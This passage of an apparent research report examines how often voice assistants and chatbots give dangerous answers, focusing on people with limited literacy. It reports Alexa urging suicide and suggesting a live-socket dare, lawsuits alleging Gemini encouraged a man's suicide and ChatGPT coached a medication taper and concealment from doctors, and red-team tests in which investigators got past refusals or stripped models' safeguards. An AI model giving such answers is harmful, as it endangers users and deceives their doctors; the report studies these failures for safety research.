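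Neither statement, as the Examiner quotes it, disputes what the former fighters said. This is slight evidence that the events happened, because the companies are in the best position to check. The evidence is weak because outsiders set up many of the accounts and supplied encryption software, so a company might have served Boko Haram without knowing it.

Sceptics can also argue that better safeguards have reduced the problem since the interviews took place. Recent tests cast some doubt on this. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. ASIS reports that models refused 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. Secondhand accounts of this test need some care because they describe the results differently. ICCT writes that a third of the models gave helpful answers, whereas DW reports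 that 32% of requests, not models, produced usable information.

Juelich responds to the companies that one provider's strong safeguards do not protect society if another provider doesn't care. A trained unit with several accounts can move to the chatbot with the weakest safeguards. Someone with limited literacy acting alone may find it harder to switch, since installing another app and opening an account usually involve reading. For that person, the safeguards on the assistant that came with the phone could matter more than the weakest safeguards on the market.

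The companies were asked about terrorists, so their statements deal with misuse. A parent who asks aloud about a child's medicine has no hostile intent for a threat team to detect, and the sceptics' arguments about trainers, manuals and boastful commanders give no reason to think a wrong dose is less likely.

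## What a single report can show about how many people follow such advice

The public usually hears about accidental harm at home only when somebody posts a complaint or talks to a reporter. In three such complaints, a person asked Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, a question and got a dangerous answer. Nobody suggested that any of the three had trouble reading, and there is no sign that anyone got hurt.

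### Three answers from a smart speaker

On 26 December 2021, Kristin Livdahl wrote on Twitter that her ten-year-old daughter had just asked the family's Echo for a challenge. They had been doing exercises set by a PE teacher on YouTube and wanted another. Alexa suggested a dare involving a live electrical socket, Gizmodo reports. Livdahl posted an image with her account, and the press quoted the answer word for word. The answer came from a web post about a dare that had spread on social media about a year earlier. Amazon replied to Livdahl the next day and later said it had fixed the error, but it did not explain why its software had picked that page. The girl knew better than to try the dare, and her mother was there.

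Some teenagers had already tried it after the dare spread online. Two in Massachusetts scorched outlets at their high school and faced arson charges, and the police issued a warning. So people do sometimes act on this instruction. But the teenagers did not need a voice assistant to find it, and their case does not show how many children would follow the instruction if a voice assistant gave it.

In the 2019 incident, Danni Morritt, a 29-year-old student paramedic, asked her Echo Dot about the cardiac cycle, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Echo goes off-script and instructs user to commit suicide*. By her account, the speaker went from describing the heartbeat to describing the damage humans do to the planet, and then urged her to kill herself. She fetched her husband, and the speaker repeated the passage to him in detail, so it is unlikely that she misheard. Alexa had told her it was reading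 from Wikipedia, so the most likely cause is that someone had vandalised the entry. Amazon said it had investigated and fixed the problem, again without giving a cause. The couple took the Echo out of their seven-year-old son's room.

The most recent case resembles that of the hypothetical woman with the bucket. In March 2026 a Reddit user asked Alexa how to remove black mould from the rubber seal of a washing machine. The answer listed four household products joined by "and", two of which give off a toxic gas when combined. Android Authority's *Alexa's latest AI blunder could have sent someone to the hospital* (2026) quotes the sentence as the user reported it and mentions no injury.

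People on Reddit guessed that the AI caused the mistake by changing "or" to "and" while shortening a list of products that the source had given as alternatives. Four days after its first article, Android Authority added a different explanation based on Amazon's reply, that the mistake was already in the source. Amazon said it had quickly fixed the problem and stopped Alexa from using that source.

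Any guess about how common such answers are depends on whether the cause was a bad article or an error in summarising. A bad article affects only the questions that lead to it, and blocking it solves the problem. A program that sometimes confuses "and" with "or" when it summarises could give dangerous answers about medicines, wiring or anything else that comes in lists. Amazon is much better placed than the Reddit user to know which explanation is right, but it also has a reason to prefer the first, because a bad article is a smaller problem.

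### From reports to injuries

A genuine report proves that a product people had in their homes responded at least once to a harmless question with an answer that could have injured them. One such case is enough to justify a fix.

A single report cannot show how often the assistant gave the answer, who else heard it or what they did next. Amazon's statements on the three incidents gave no count of the people who had received the same reply. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the number afterwards, because once the company has fixed the answer, repeating the question no longer produces it. Morritt's husband heard the passage only because he came immediately.

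Two simple equations show what is missing:

reports = dangerous answers × chance that someone reports one

harms = dangerous answers × chance that someone follows one and is injured

The second chance covers the last three of the six steps from question to injury: understanding the answer, following it and getting hurt.

The same number of reports can be consistent with almost no injuries or with thousands. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that there have been ten reports. If one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a report, there were 1,000 such answers. If only one in 100,000 does, there were 1,000,000. Suppose also that between one in 100,000 and one in 100 of these answers injures somebody. The lowest estimate of harm is then 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.01 injuries, and the highest is 1,000,000 × 1/100, or 10,000 injuries.

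Dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown number of dangerous answers:

harms = reports × (chance of injury ÷ chance of a report)

Collecting more reports therefore does little to narrow the estimate. Twenty reports instead of ten would double both ends of the range, which would still span a factor of a million. Each of the two chances is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so a study that narrowed either one to a factor of ten would shrink the overall range a hundredfold.

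Ten reports do not show how likely injury is or how likely it is to be reported. Readers who take them as a sign of many more unreported cases are assuming a high chance of injury and a low chance of reporting, while those who dismiss them as isolated cases are assuming the opposite.

Injury reports offer a limited test of the upper end of the range, because injured people have more reason to complain than people who laughed the answer off. If 10,000 people had been hurt and one in 1,000 of them had gone public, the expected number of injury reports would be about ten, and the probability of seeing none would be about 1 in 22,000. But if only one injured person in 100,000 goes public, the expected number is 0.1, and there would be no reports about 90% of the time. That lower rate could be realistic, because someone who coughs for an evening after cleaning a washing machine may blame the bleach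 without thinking of the voice assistant, and a doctor who treats them may not ask where the idea came from.

### What drug regulators do with reports

Drug regulators face the same problem. Doctors and patients can report side effects they suspect a medicine has caused, and an unusual cluster of reports is a reason to investigate. Regulators don't treat the number of reports as a rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and some of the reported ones had another cause. Publicity also distorts the count, since people are more likely to report a side effect they have just read about in the news. To find the rate, researchers follow a known number of patients who took the drug and count how many fall ill.

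In each of the three incidents, Amazon received a complaint and removed the fault, which corresponds to acting on a signal. The equivalent of following patients would be to search Alexa's records for everyone who received the answer and ask them what they did. Only Amazon could do this, and it would raise privacy questions, but it would give an estimate of how many people followed the advice, which Reddit posts cannot provide however many there are.

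Complaints and a company's own records can give very different impressions of a problem's size. *How chatting with a bot can lead to tragedy*, an article by Kaspersky, a security firm that sells parental-control software, reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has received 200 complaints about ChatGPT since its launch. The article also cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people.

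These figures measure different things. People can become manic for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, only some of the complaints concern mental health, and most people outside the United States would not think of writing to an American agency. Even so, someone who had only the 200 complaints could hardly have guessed that the company's own estimate would be in the hundreds of thousands. Neither figure separates speech from typing or measures literacy.

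### Why silence from people with limited literacy is weak evidence

Livdahl wrote a tweet, and the washing-machine question became news because somebody wrote about it on Reddit. Most other ways of reporting a dangerous answer also require writing, such as posting screenshots, filling in complaint forms and emailing journalists. Suing means finding a lawyer and dealing with many documents. Someone with limited literacy could send a voice message or ask an intermediary to write for them, but that takes extra effort, and they may not know that anyone would want to hear from them.

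People also have to notice that the answer was wrong before they can complain, which is harder for someone who cannot check it against a label. If they follow the advice and nothing happens, they may never find out that it was dangerous. Limited literacy can therefore make a report less likely and an injury more likely, both of which raise the ratio in the last equation.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group of readers and a group of people with limited literacy each hear 10,000 dangerous answers. The readers report one in 1,000, and the second group reports one in 100,000. The public would then see about ten complaints from the readers and probably none from the second group, even if the second group suffered just as many injuries, or ten times as many.

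Even a large collection of complaints does not show how many people follow harmful advice. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined what Reddit users wrote about seven families of AI models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, between November 2022 and June 2025. They filtered 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments down to 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments, then had a language model sort the problems people described. Failures of accuracy and reliability came up most often. The study helps show what bothers people who write on Reddit, but it did not measure how often any problem occurs or separate voice from text.

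Li and colleagues chose Reddit partly because its users post without being asked, which they think captures more authentic experience than interviews or surveys do. This advantage disappears for people with limited literacy, because an interviewer can visit someone who cannot write, but a collection of Reddit posts will miss them almost entirely. The researchers made this worse by gathering top-ranking posts and dropping comments of ten words or fewer, which is a sensible way to remove "lol" and "thanks" but favours people who write easily and at some length.

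People with limited literacy would make hardly any public complaints whether or not many of them were being injured, so the lack of complaints should barely change anyone's opinion about how common such injuries are. None of this is evidence that the injuries are common. People with limited literacy may rarely use voice assistants for dangerous tasks, or they may ask a neighbour before acting.

### When no injuries means something

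An absence of injuries becomes informative when somebody knows how many cases they have watched. Suppose each case has the same chance *p* of ending in an injury. The chance of seeing no injuries in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As *p* rises, a clean record becomes harder to explain as luck. Statisticians usually draw the line where that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

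Under the rule of three, if there are no injuries in *n* observed cases, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If researchers followed 300 people who had heard a dangerous answer and found that none was injured, they could put the injury rate below about 1%. They would have to follow 300,000 people without finding an injury to put it below about one in 100,000, the low end of the invented range. Even if a small study finds no injuries, there could still be many when millions of people use the product.

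The three Alexa incidents are too few to show much about how many people follow such advice. With *n* = 3, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 100%, which excludes no rate. The rule is a poor approximation for small numbers, but even the exact calculation allows a rate of up to 63%.

The sample is also biased towards people who would not follow such advice. Livdahl and Morritt spoke up because they recognised at once that something was wrong, and people who recognise a dangerous answer are the least likely to follow it.

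*n* must count only observed cases, in which someone received a dangerous answer and an injury would have come to light. The millions of people who own a smart speaker can't be used as *n*, because most of them never received such an answer and nobody checked on those who did. No one has published an *n* for people with limited literacy, so three divided by *n* can't be calculated for them.

### Two deaths with chat logs

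A complaint usually records only one answer. In two American lawsuits over deaths, the families also have long records of what the person asked and what the chatbot replied. One of the people who died spoke to the chatbot, and the other wrote to it. Former fighters' memories of their chatbots cannot provide such a record.

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early October 2025, about two months after he began talking to Google's chatbot Gemini. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that his father found chat logs on his computer that filled 2,000 printed pages. According to the father's lawsuit, harmless conversations turned dangerous after Gavalas started using Gemini Live, a voice mode, and upgraded to a model that could respond to the emotion in a user's voice. He came to regard the chatbot as his wife. The suit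 alleges that Gemini sent him on missions to obtain a robot body for it and, when those failed, persuaded him that they could be together only if he died.

With the logs, readers can settle some questions that an ordinary complaint would leave open. Gavalas told the chatbot that he had gone to a storage site near Miami's airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck that never came. The logs therefore recorded him acting on the chatbot's instructions as it happened, though only by his own account. The transcripts also help test each side's claims. The complaint, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google responds to wrongful death lawsuit in Gemini-related suicide*, alleges that Google designed Gemini to "never break character". Taken literally, that is wrong, because Jargon reports that the chatbot reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role play, and sometimes tried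 to end the conversation, but the story resumed. On his last day, the chatbot directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times but also urged him on.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini made clear it was AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". A spokesperson described the conversations as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the claims are about the chatbot's output rather than its design and that courts have consistently rejected product liability claims of that kind, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). The dispute is therefore more about whether the law treats the chatbot's words as a product defect, and whether they caused his death, than about what the chatbot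 said.

Nobody can find out, even from a 2,000-page transcript, how Gavalas would have fared without the chatbot. He was estranged from his wife, though his father knew of no mental-health problems. The transcript also leaves out the sound of the conversation, which would be the most important evidence if Gemini's voice made the difference. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, argues that Gemini could understand Gavalas's mood and answer in a human way.

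The other lawsuit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who died of a seizure in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse it of effectively practising medicine without a licence. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that they also say it advised her to hide changes from her doctors.

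Citing the New York Times, Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that by 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT. When she asked about cutting up her pills without telling the doctor, ChatGPT said yes and called this a common practice that some doctors tolerate. It also gave the practice a technical-sounding name that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard. That exchange seems to have been about an antidepressant, so it shows how ChatGPT talked about her medicines but doesn't prove what it said about the epilepsy drug.

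No court has tested the claim that tapering contributed to Wan's death, as EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) points out. The claim is plausible, since stopping such a medicine suddenly or without supervision is known to be dangerous. But the drugs had been working less well since about 2021, and Wan had been having seizures almost every day, so the court will have to separate the effect of the taper from the effect of the illness.

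Neither case is about limited literacy. Gavalas ran the daily operations of his father's company. Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, and nothing suggests that she had difficulty reading its replies. She could have read a leaflet or searched for a second opinion, and she had a doctor. If the allegations are true, these opportunities to check did not save her, so being able to look things up does not guarantee safety. But one death cannot show whether people who can read are safer on average.

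These lawsuits also cannot show how often chatbots contribute to a death. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Edelson also represents families in two cases against OpenAI. How many such cases become public depends partly on how many families find a lawyer who takes them. Google could search its own records for similar conversations, but Edelson says it is unclear whether any human reviewer saw even Gavalas's most alarming conversations. The lawsuit against Google asks the court to make the company send crisis-level conversations to human reviewers, according to IBTimes UK. If Google did so and published the totals, outsiders would have a count that did not depend on relatives filing lawsuits.

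For now, discovering such cases depends on relatives. Joel Gavalas found the logs because he searched his son's computer about two weeks after the death and could read them. A family that cannot read might keep a dead relative's phone for years without learning what the assistant had said.

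## How often voice assistants give dangerous answers

Complaints and lawsuits leave out the questions that got a safe answer. In a systematic test, researchers choose a set of questions, put every one to the assistant and count the safe and dangerous answers. The rate they find applies only to the questions they chose. Some researchers have asked for ordinary health advice, which can expose errors that lead to accidental harm. Most recent tests use requests that an assistant should refuse, so they measure how often it helps with misuse.

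### Audits of older assistants

Older assistants failed mostly by giving no usable answer. In a 2023 study in JAMA Network Open, the emergency physician Adam Landman and his colleagues asked Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana eight questions about resuscitating someone whose heart has stopped. Popular Science's *Don't ask Siri and Alexa for CPR instructions* reports that 34% of the replies gave instructions, some of them only as text, and that fewer than a third suggested calling the emergency services. Of 17 sets of instructions the researchers examined, apparently including some written by language models, 71% explained where to put the hands, but only 35% gave a speed for the compressions.

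*Are Voice Assistants a Reliable Source of Health Information?* (Stanford HAI, 2021) reports a similar result for cancer-screening advice. Five researchers asked the same four assistants whether they should be screened for 11 types of cancer. Alexa usually replied that it didn't know. Siri tended to show web pages without speaking an answer, which is useless to someone who cannot read them. Google Assistant and Cortana answered aloud and were accurate 64% and 45% of the time, respectively. Experts disagree about what age to start some of these screenings, so a few of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

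"I don't know" is not a dangerous answer in itself, because it gives the user no instructions to follow, but someone could still die if the user spends minutes on the assistant before calling an ambulance. Researchers asked the questions in both audits of voice assistants, and neither audit measured literacy or injuries.

The audits are also a poor guide to current assistants. A program that chooses among stored replies may have none that fits the question, but a language model nearly always produces an answer. Some questions that used to get no answer may now get a fluent but wrong one.

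### Requests that an assistant should refuse

Tests of current chatbots have mostly used requests for help with violence. Tech Against Terrorism published its test of 27 models in July 2026. The prompts were all text, according to the organisation's account, *Guardrails Under Test*, and all in English, according to its press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026).

The testers counted an answer as help if it went beyond what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time, which they judged by running equivalent web searches. About a third of the answers met this standard. Full refusals made up 57% of answers. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway, and could easily be miscounted as refusals. The refusal rate was around 80% for questions about explosives but only about a third for some other weapons.

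The one-third figure is probably too high for ordinary chatbots facing these questions. Someone had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without those two, the average would fall to about 28%, assuming every model received the same number of prompts and all of the two models' compliant answers counted as help. However, the testers regard their figures as a lower bound because they asked no follow-up questions.

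This scoring method does not measure accidental harm. Confident nonsense counted as no help because it brings an attacker no closer to a working weapon, yet wrong advice about chemicals could easily injure the person who follows it.

In a newer test by the same organisation, three in five models failed, a figure that has been widely quoted. CBS News reports that the test covered more than 130 models and that one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail. A model could therefore fail after hundreds of good answers. The figure also seems to describe altered models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026) reports that the testers had removed the models' ability to refuse, and that the original versions did refuse such requests. One of Meta's models fell from 97 points out of 100 to about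 3. If this account is right, the result is weak evidence about the assistant that comes with a phone, and it does little to undermine the AI companies' claim that their safeguards have improved.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four leading chatbots in spring 2026. It counted an answer as help if the information could assist an attack and proved viable when investigators checked it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. All four systems produced such information, each in under 12 hours, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The information was not new, but the systems put it together in hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months.

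The four-out-of-four result shows what a determined and fairly skilled person can obtain, not how often plain questions get dangerous answers. In every case, the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, which the investigators then got round. Someone who gave up after one refusal would have obtained much less.

In another test, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate worked with CNN to pose as 13-year-old boys planning violence. They tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, and eight were willing to assist, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that the investigation covered more than 700 responses and that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in virtually every exchange. Eight in ten is again the share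 of chatbots willing to assist, not the share of answers that were dangerous.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of these four tests used speech. None of them measured literacy or tracked what people did with the answers.

### The same question typed and spoken

Early comparisons suggested that models refuse harmful requests less often when the requests are spoken. The survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025) concluded that models often accepted harmful spoken requests even when they could refuse similar written ones. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025), researchers gave models the same harmful questions as text and as synthetic speech in a neutral tone. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 0.96% of the typed questions and 6.92% of the spoken ones. For Typhoon-audio,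 the figures were 56% and 84%.

Newer models have mostly closed this gap, at least when the audio is clear. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to matched text and audio requests in English and Chinese. Its plainly harmful requests covered 20 subcategories, including hazardous medical advice and crime. When no one tried to defeat the safeguards, GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91% of these requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests when they were typed and 92.1% when they were spoken in clean audio. The researchers concluded that models refuse spoken requests almost as reliably as typed ones.

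*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) found more worrying results with real voices. Participants read harmful statements or requests aloud in English, French, Italian, Spanish or German and added a short typed question. The researchers compared eight models' answers with their answers to the same content in text alone. Overall, the odds of a harmful or borderline answer were about 0.4 times as high for typed requests as for spoken ones. The increase with speech occurred mainly in models that anyone can download, and the two closed Gemini models showed no clear increase.

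Most of the open models also became less safe when the researchers attached a silent recording to a typed request. Recognition errors cannot explain this, because the words were the same and the recording contained no speech. More likely, these models learned to refuse mostly from written examples, and any audio makes the input look less like those examples.

The choice of model affected the rate of harmful answers much more than whether requests were spoken. GPT-realtime-2 gave a fully harmful answer 1.1% of the time and Voxtral 21.9%. These rates are probably too low, because another AI model graded the answers. Savoldi and colleagues checked its grades against those of human graders and found that it flagged only 57% of the answers that people considered unsafe and rated most of the rest as borderline. However, almost a third of the requests were about stereotypes, and answers to these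 may be offensive without causing physical harm.

The two studies disagree partly because of how they prepared the audio. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips that a speech recogniser transcribed badly, so they tested whether a model refuses a harmful request it has heard correctly. Savoldi and colleagues kept natural voices but typed half of the request to reduce misunderstandings, which someone who cannot write could not do. Neither study shows what happens when an ordinary person asks the whole question aloud in a noisy room.

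Other comparisons also suggest that speech has no uniform effect. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found only small differences in how toxic the answers were. Phi4 tended to be more toxic when it received audio, and Qwen2 when it received text. An overall "unsafe" rate that includes privacy and psychological harm may also exaggerate the risk of injury. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), most models gave fewer unsafe answers to audio questions about physical harm than to audio questions in general. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the difference was 9.2 percentage points.

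The safety of an answer can also depend on who is speaking, which a transcript would hide. Instructions for using a power drill may be fine for an adult but dangerous for a ten-year-old. Wang and colleagues asked harmless questions of this kind in a child's voice, after reminding the models that the sound might matter. GPT-4o-Audio, which OpenAI has since retired, answered every question as though an adult had asked. Gemini-3-Pro did so 59.5% of the time. When the researchers gave text models the same questions with a written note that the speaker was a child, the best model responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The models could therefore respond appropriately to a child, but often failed to when only the voice showed that the speaker was one. This matters in families where a child operates the phone for a parent who cannot read.

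### Hausa and other poorly supported languages

Voice assistants give dangerous answers more often outside English, even in languages with plenty of training data. In *RedVox*, the average share of fully harmful answers was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other four languages, all European and well supported. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo have far less training data, and *LSR* (2026) notes that safety researchers have largely ignored them. It cites an earlier finding that one common form of safety training cuts harmful output by about 45% in well-supported languages but only 20% in poorly supported ones. If a model gave harmful answers to 40% of bad requests in both groups before this training, the rate would fall to 22% in well-supported languages and 32% in poorly supported ones.

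Refusal counts in such languages can be misleading. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), researchers typed 500 harmful prompts in Hausa into a model that had received no extra training for the task. It appeared to refuse all 500, but the grader rated 96.2% of these refusals as low quality, and inspection showed that the model often had not engaged with the prompt. The model was safe mainly because its Hausa was poor, and it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless Hausa questions.

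*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) also found this pattern in Chinese and Hindi. It checked 200 harmless answers in those languages from four fairly small models, and only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model objected to the language or failed to produce a usable answer. Real refusals were much more common among larger models.

A model that writes poorly in a language can still cause harm in it. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared English with ten African languages and found many more answers in the African languages that were both unsafe and badly written. A garbled answer may be useless to an attacker, but a parent who understands half of a dosing instruction could still act on it.

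Models may refuse harmful requests less often in languages such as Hausa and Somali because safety training has not reached those languages, or they may appear to refuse more often because they barely understand the question. Any protection from poor comprehension is temporary, because as a model's Hausa improves, it will understand more harmful requests and its developers will have to teach it to refuse them.

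Like Alexa in 2021, the untuned Hausa model usually gives no help to someone with an honest question. The big commercial chatbots are presumably better, since Juelich found them fairly accurate in Hausa. All these studies of African languages used text, so they did not measure how well assistants recognize spoken Hausa or how they answer people who cannot read it.

### How a misheard word becomes a dangerous answer

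Suppose a father asks how much fever medicine to give his son, who weighs fifteen kilos. With a television on, "fifteen" sounds much like "fifty". A speech recogniser usually chooses the word that better fits the sentence, but here both fit. It chooses "fifty" and passes that on as text, often with no sign that "fifteen" was almost as likely.

The dose depends on the child's weight, so the language model calculates it for fifty kilos, and the result is more than three times the correct dose. Safety checks on the transcript and the answer don't catch the error, because the misheard question is innocent and the dose is normal for a fifty-kilo child.

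The father's best chance of catching the mistake is to hear the wrong weight in the reply. He will probably notice it if the reply begins "For a child of fifty kilos", but he can't if the reply gives only the number of spoonfuls. A literate parent might still see the wrong weight on the screen. If the father had mentioned that the boy was three years old, a good model might have questioned the weight.

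Drug names carry a similar risk, since a speech recogniser may replace a rare word with a more common one. People already confuse hydroxyzine, which relieves itching, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

When a speech recogniser drops the word "not", an accurate answer can mislead the user. For example, a mother asks which painkillers she should not give a baby, but the assistant receives the question without the "not" and lists the safe ones. She takes this as a list of painkillers to avoid and chooses one that isn't on it.

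Engineers usually measure recognition by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

This treats all words alike, so losing "please" costs as much as losing "not". For safety, the important question is whether the few words that determine the answer survive. If each word has a chance *w* of going wrong, independently of the others, and *k* words are critical, the chance of losing at least one is

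1 − (1 − *w*)ᵏ

If a question has three critical words, an assistant with a word error rate of 5% will mishear at least one of them in about 14% of questions, and an assistant with an error rate of 20% will do so in about 49%. Most of these errors would lead to nonsense, an irrelevant answer or a request to repeat the question, so the share of questions that get a dangerous answer should be much smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

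The available measurements suggest that speech recognition is less accurate for some accents than others. Wang and colleagues ran their synthetic clips through Whisper, a widely used recogniser, and discarded any with a word error rate above 5%. This removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8% in Indian-accented English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across varieties of Chinese. One mistake in an English question of fewer than 20 words exceeds the limit, so for short questions these figures are roughly the share in which Whisper got something wrong. Whisper would presumably make more mistakes with real people speaking in their kitchens than with a clean synthetic voice.

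*RedVox* used real voices and found that five of the eight models treated native and non-native speakers of English about equally. GPT-realtime-2 showed the largest difference, apparently because it understood non-native speakers less well. The speakers had different accents, but they were researchers with similar levels of education. Neither study included an African language, and results for accented English are a poor guide to how models would respond to a Hausa speaker who has never been to school.

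Misunderstanding requests can make an assistant look safer than it is. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of harmful answers in *RedVox*, but in 9.9% of cases its answer was safe only because it had misunderstood the request. This protects people when the request is for a weapon, but when the model misunderstands a parent's question about a child's medicine, the parent gets no help or, occasionally, the wrong dose.

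### Questions from people with limited literacy

No published test seems to have asked a current voice assistant real spoken questions from people with limited literacy and counted the dangerous answers. Existing rates cannot show how often these users get dangerous answers, because almost all of the rates come from lists of requests that an assistant should refuse, and ordinary users rarely make such requests.

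Suppose a voice assistant receives 100,000 spoken questions, of which 100 are requests for help with violence and 10,000 are honest questions about medicines, cleaning products or wiring. If it answers 5% of the violent requests and 1% of the honest questions dangerously, it gives five dangerous answers to the first group and 100 to the second. In this hypothetical case, the honest questions produce 20 times as many dangerous answers despite their lower rate. A benchmark made up of violent requests would miss those 100 answers.

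A useful study would record people asking about things they need to know, in their own language and with the usual noise around them. Someone with local medical or technical knowledge would judge each spoken answer, counting unusable answers separately from dangerous ones. The researchers could also type a correct transcript of each question into the same assistant. If the typed question got a safe answer and the spoken one did not, they could attribute the difference to speech. If the rate of dangerous answers were around 1%, about 1,500 questions would be enough to estimate it to within half a percentage point.

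That is a manageable number, and the older audits needed only a few researchers and a list of questions. Recruiting speakers would probably be harder. Only half of *RedVox*'s participants agreed to make their recordings public, even though they were researchers who understood what the data were for. People who cannot read a consent form would need someone to explain it aloud, and many might not want strangers to hear them ask about their health.

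## How people with limited literacy use and judge spoken AI answers

About fifteen years before ChatGPT, researchers were testing spoken phone systems with people who could not read. The systems mostly played recorded speech, so they could not generate a wrong dose. None of the researchers measured injuries, but they closely observed how participants dealt with an automated voice.

### Before chatbots

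Medhi, Sagar and Toyama (2007), in *Text-Free User Interfaces for Illiterate and Semiliterate Users*, describe more than 180 hours of work with women in three Bangalore slums, most of them domestic workers who had left school by the sixth grade. The researchers wanted to build a job-search program that women who could not read could use without help, so they replaced the text with drawings and recorded speech. The drawings needed a lot of testing. The women took a standard house icon for a village hut, which confused them because they expected employers to live in tall apartment blocks. They thought a drawing of a kitchen meant a place rather than cooking until the designers added steam puffing from a kettle. The designers kept numerals because the women recognised them easily.

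*Designing Mobile Interfaces for Novice and Low-Literacy Users* (Medhi, Patnaik and colleagues, 2011) later compared text, speech and pictures by asking 58 adults in Bangalore, who could read isolated words at most, to send 400 rupees to a sibling by phone. None of the 20 people with text menus succeeded, while all 20 with pictures and a recorded voice did. Of the 18 who had only a voice, 13 succeeded, taking about five minutes on average, compared with 13 minutes for the picture group.

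A researcher listened to the callers and chose which recording to play, so speech recognition did not cause the five failures. Some callers did not know banking terms even in their own language. Others thought they were talking to a real person and kept saying things like "Can't understand what you are saying, Sir". All seven people who had used an automated phone service before completed the task, compared with six of the 11 who had not. The picture group had also watched an introductory video, while the voice group had only heard an explanation, so pictures may not be the only reason the picture group did better.

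Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether people should respond to an automated voice service on the phone by speaking or by pressing keys. In *Speech vs. touch-tone*, Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues (2009) tested a health information line with community health workers in Pakistan and found that speech worked better for both literate and low-literate users. In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) tested a farming advice line with 45 farmers in Gujarat, in western India. Nearly three-quarters of the farmers had less than an eighth-grade education. The farmers completed 74% of tasks with the keypad and 61% with speech.

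A third study, Grover, Plauche and colleagues (2009), in *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems*, found that low-literate users in Botswana preferred the keypad. In slides for a talk about the Gujarat experiment, Patel and colleagues set the three side by side:

| Study | Participants | Training first | Speech recognition accuracy | Better results with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
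| Sherwani and colleagues | Health workers, Pakistan | Yes | 93% | Speech |
| Patel and colleagues | Farmers, India | No | 94% | Keypad |
| Grover and colleagues | Hospital staff, Botswana | Yes | 100% (a person listened) | No significant difference |

Speech recognition was about equally good in Pakistan and India, so it cannot explain why the results differ. Training is a better explanation. In *Voice Interfaces for Underserved Communities*, Vashistha and Raza (2021) say that the Pakistani system performed well once someone had guided the health workers through it. But health workers also differ from farmers in other ways, and the tasks were different.

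The Gujarat system accepted only single words. A farmer who said "I want to ask a question" got an apology, and many found it unnatural to talk in commands. Farmers also had trouble recovering from mistakes. They completed 67% of spoken tasks when the system recognised every word, but only 42% when it misheard at least one. Speech did slightly better than the keypad only among the most educated farmers. Patel and colleagues took this to suggest that people with less schooling have more trouble recovering from errors.

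Today's voice assistants accept whole sentences, so the first problem has largely gone. The second can now be harder to notice. A farmer who landed in the wrong menu could usually tell that something had gone wrong, but a chatbot that mishears a question may give a fluent answer to a different one.

Practice helps people operate voice services. Polly, a phone service in Pakistan that let callers record their voices, distort them and send the result to friends, attracted 165,000 users, mainly young men with little education. Vashistha and Raza report that users answered menus faster and made fewer mistakes as they gained experience. But someone can become very good at operating such a service without ever having to judge whether what it says is true.

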